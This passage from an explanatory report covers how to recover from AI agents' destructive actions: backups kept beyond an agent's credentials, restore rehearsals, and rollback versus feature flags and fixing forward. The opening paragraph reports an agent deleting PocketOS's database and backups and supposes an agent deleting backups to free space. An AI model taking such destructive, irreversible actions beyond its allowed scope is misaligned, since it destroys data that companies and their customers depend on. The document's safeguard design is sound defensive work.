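A backup helps only if it survives the action that destroyed the original. PocketOS lost both its database and its backups because they were in the same volume, which the agent deleted. Storing a copy elsewhere gives little more protection if the agent's credential can delete that copy too. An agent might delete a backup on purpose, for example to free disk space during an outage.

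A company should keep backups in a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives. It can also set a retention period during which nobody can delete or overwrite the backups. The agent may request a restore, but another program or a person should carry it out. This conflicts with Waghmare and Sufi's condition that the agent can restore the old state without help, so recovery will be slower than an exact undo, but the delay is worth it for a deleted database.

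The age of a backup determines how much data is lost. If the last copy dates from midnight and an agent deletes the database at 6 p.m., a restore leaves out 18 hours of orders. More frequent copies, or a continuous record of changes stored outside the agent's reach, reduce this loss. A delay before permanent deletion, like the 48 hours that Railway now applies, prevents the loss if somebody notices the deletion in time.

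Engineers also have to rehearse the restore. A backup program can report success every night even though it leaves out a table, or the only decryption key is stored on the server the backups are meant to replace. In a rehearsal, engineers restore the data into a separate database, start the application on it, check recent records and time the whole process, which may take five hours when the company expected 20 minutes.

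Practicing recovery matters because an attempt can destroy the remaining data, as with the damaged database in InfraBench. Restoring the backup into a new database preserves the damaged one, which may hold orders that the backup lacks.

### When others have built on the change

An action gets harder to undo as time passes, because other people and programs keep changing the system. Suppose an agent raises the number of copies of a service from three to five, and an engineer then raises it to eight for a sale. Restoring the recorded state, as Stratus does, would cut the service to three copies during the sale. Subtracting the two copies the agent added, as Bindschaedler's software does, would leave six, which is also wrong if the engineer wanted eight in total.

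Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's changes to text files that somebody else had since edited. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the later work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a decision when they overlapped. An agent in production should likewise check whether anything has changed since its write, and ask an engineer if an undo would remove somebody else's work.

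Rolling back a software release is often the right repair if the release was the only recent change. Habibi and Leon-Garcia built such a case, in which a bad image used up processor time. The correct repair was to return to the previous image, although adding capacity looked reasonable.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google expect rolling back software to become riskier as AI tools write more code. They call the difficulty the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the pull requests in which programmers propose changes. Suppose version 100 worked, version 101 introduced a fault, and engineers discover it at version 140. Returning to version 100 removes the fault but also 39 later changes, which may include security patches. Removing only the faulty change may not work if later code depends on it.

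The risk that a rollback removes an essential fix grows with the pace of change. If each later change has a 2% chance of being an essential fix, a rollback past 10 of them has an 18% chance of removing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that organisations are aiming for up to a fourfold increase in productivity. If that meant four times as many changes in the same period, the rollback would go past 40 changes and the chance would be 55%.

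One proposed alternative is the feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. An engineer or agent can disable the faulty feature in seconds and leave the other changes in place. This only works if programmers have already put the faulty code behind a flag and the program can run with the flag off. Turning off a feature also doesn't repair records it has already damaged.

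The other alternative is to fix forward, which means leaving the later changes in place and releasing a small patch for the fault. Google wants AI tools to write and deploy such patches automatically, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no measurements for this approach. Fixing forward demands more of an agent than rolling back, because the agent must diagnose the fault correctly and write code that nobody has run in production, rather than just identify the last version that worked. During an outage, turning off the feature first would give the agent and its reviewers time to test the patch.
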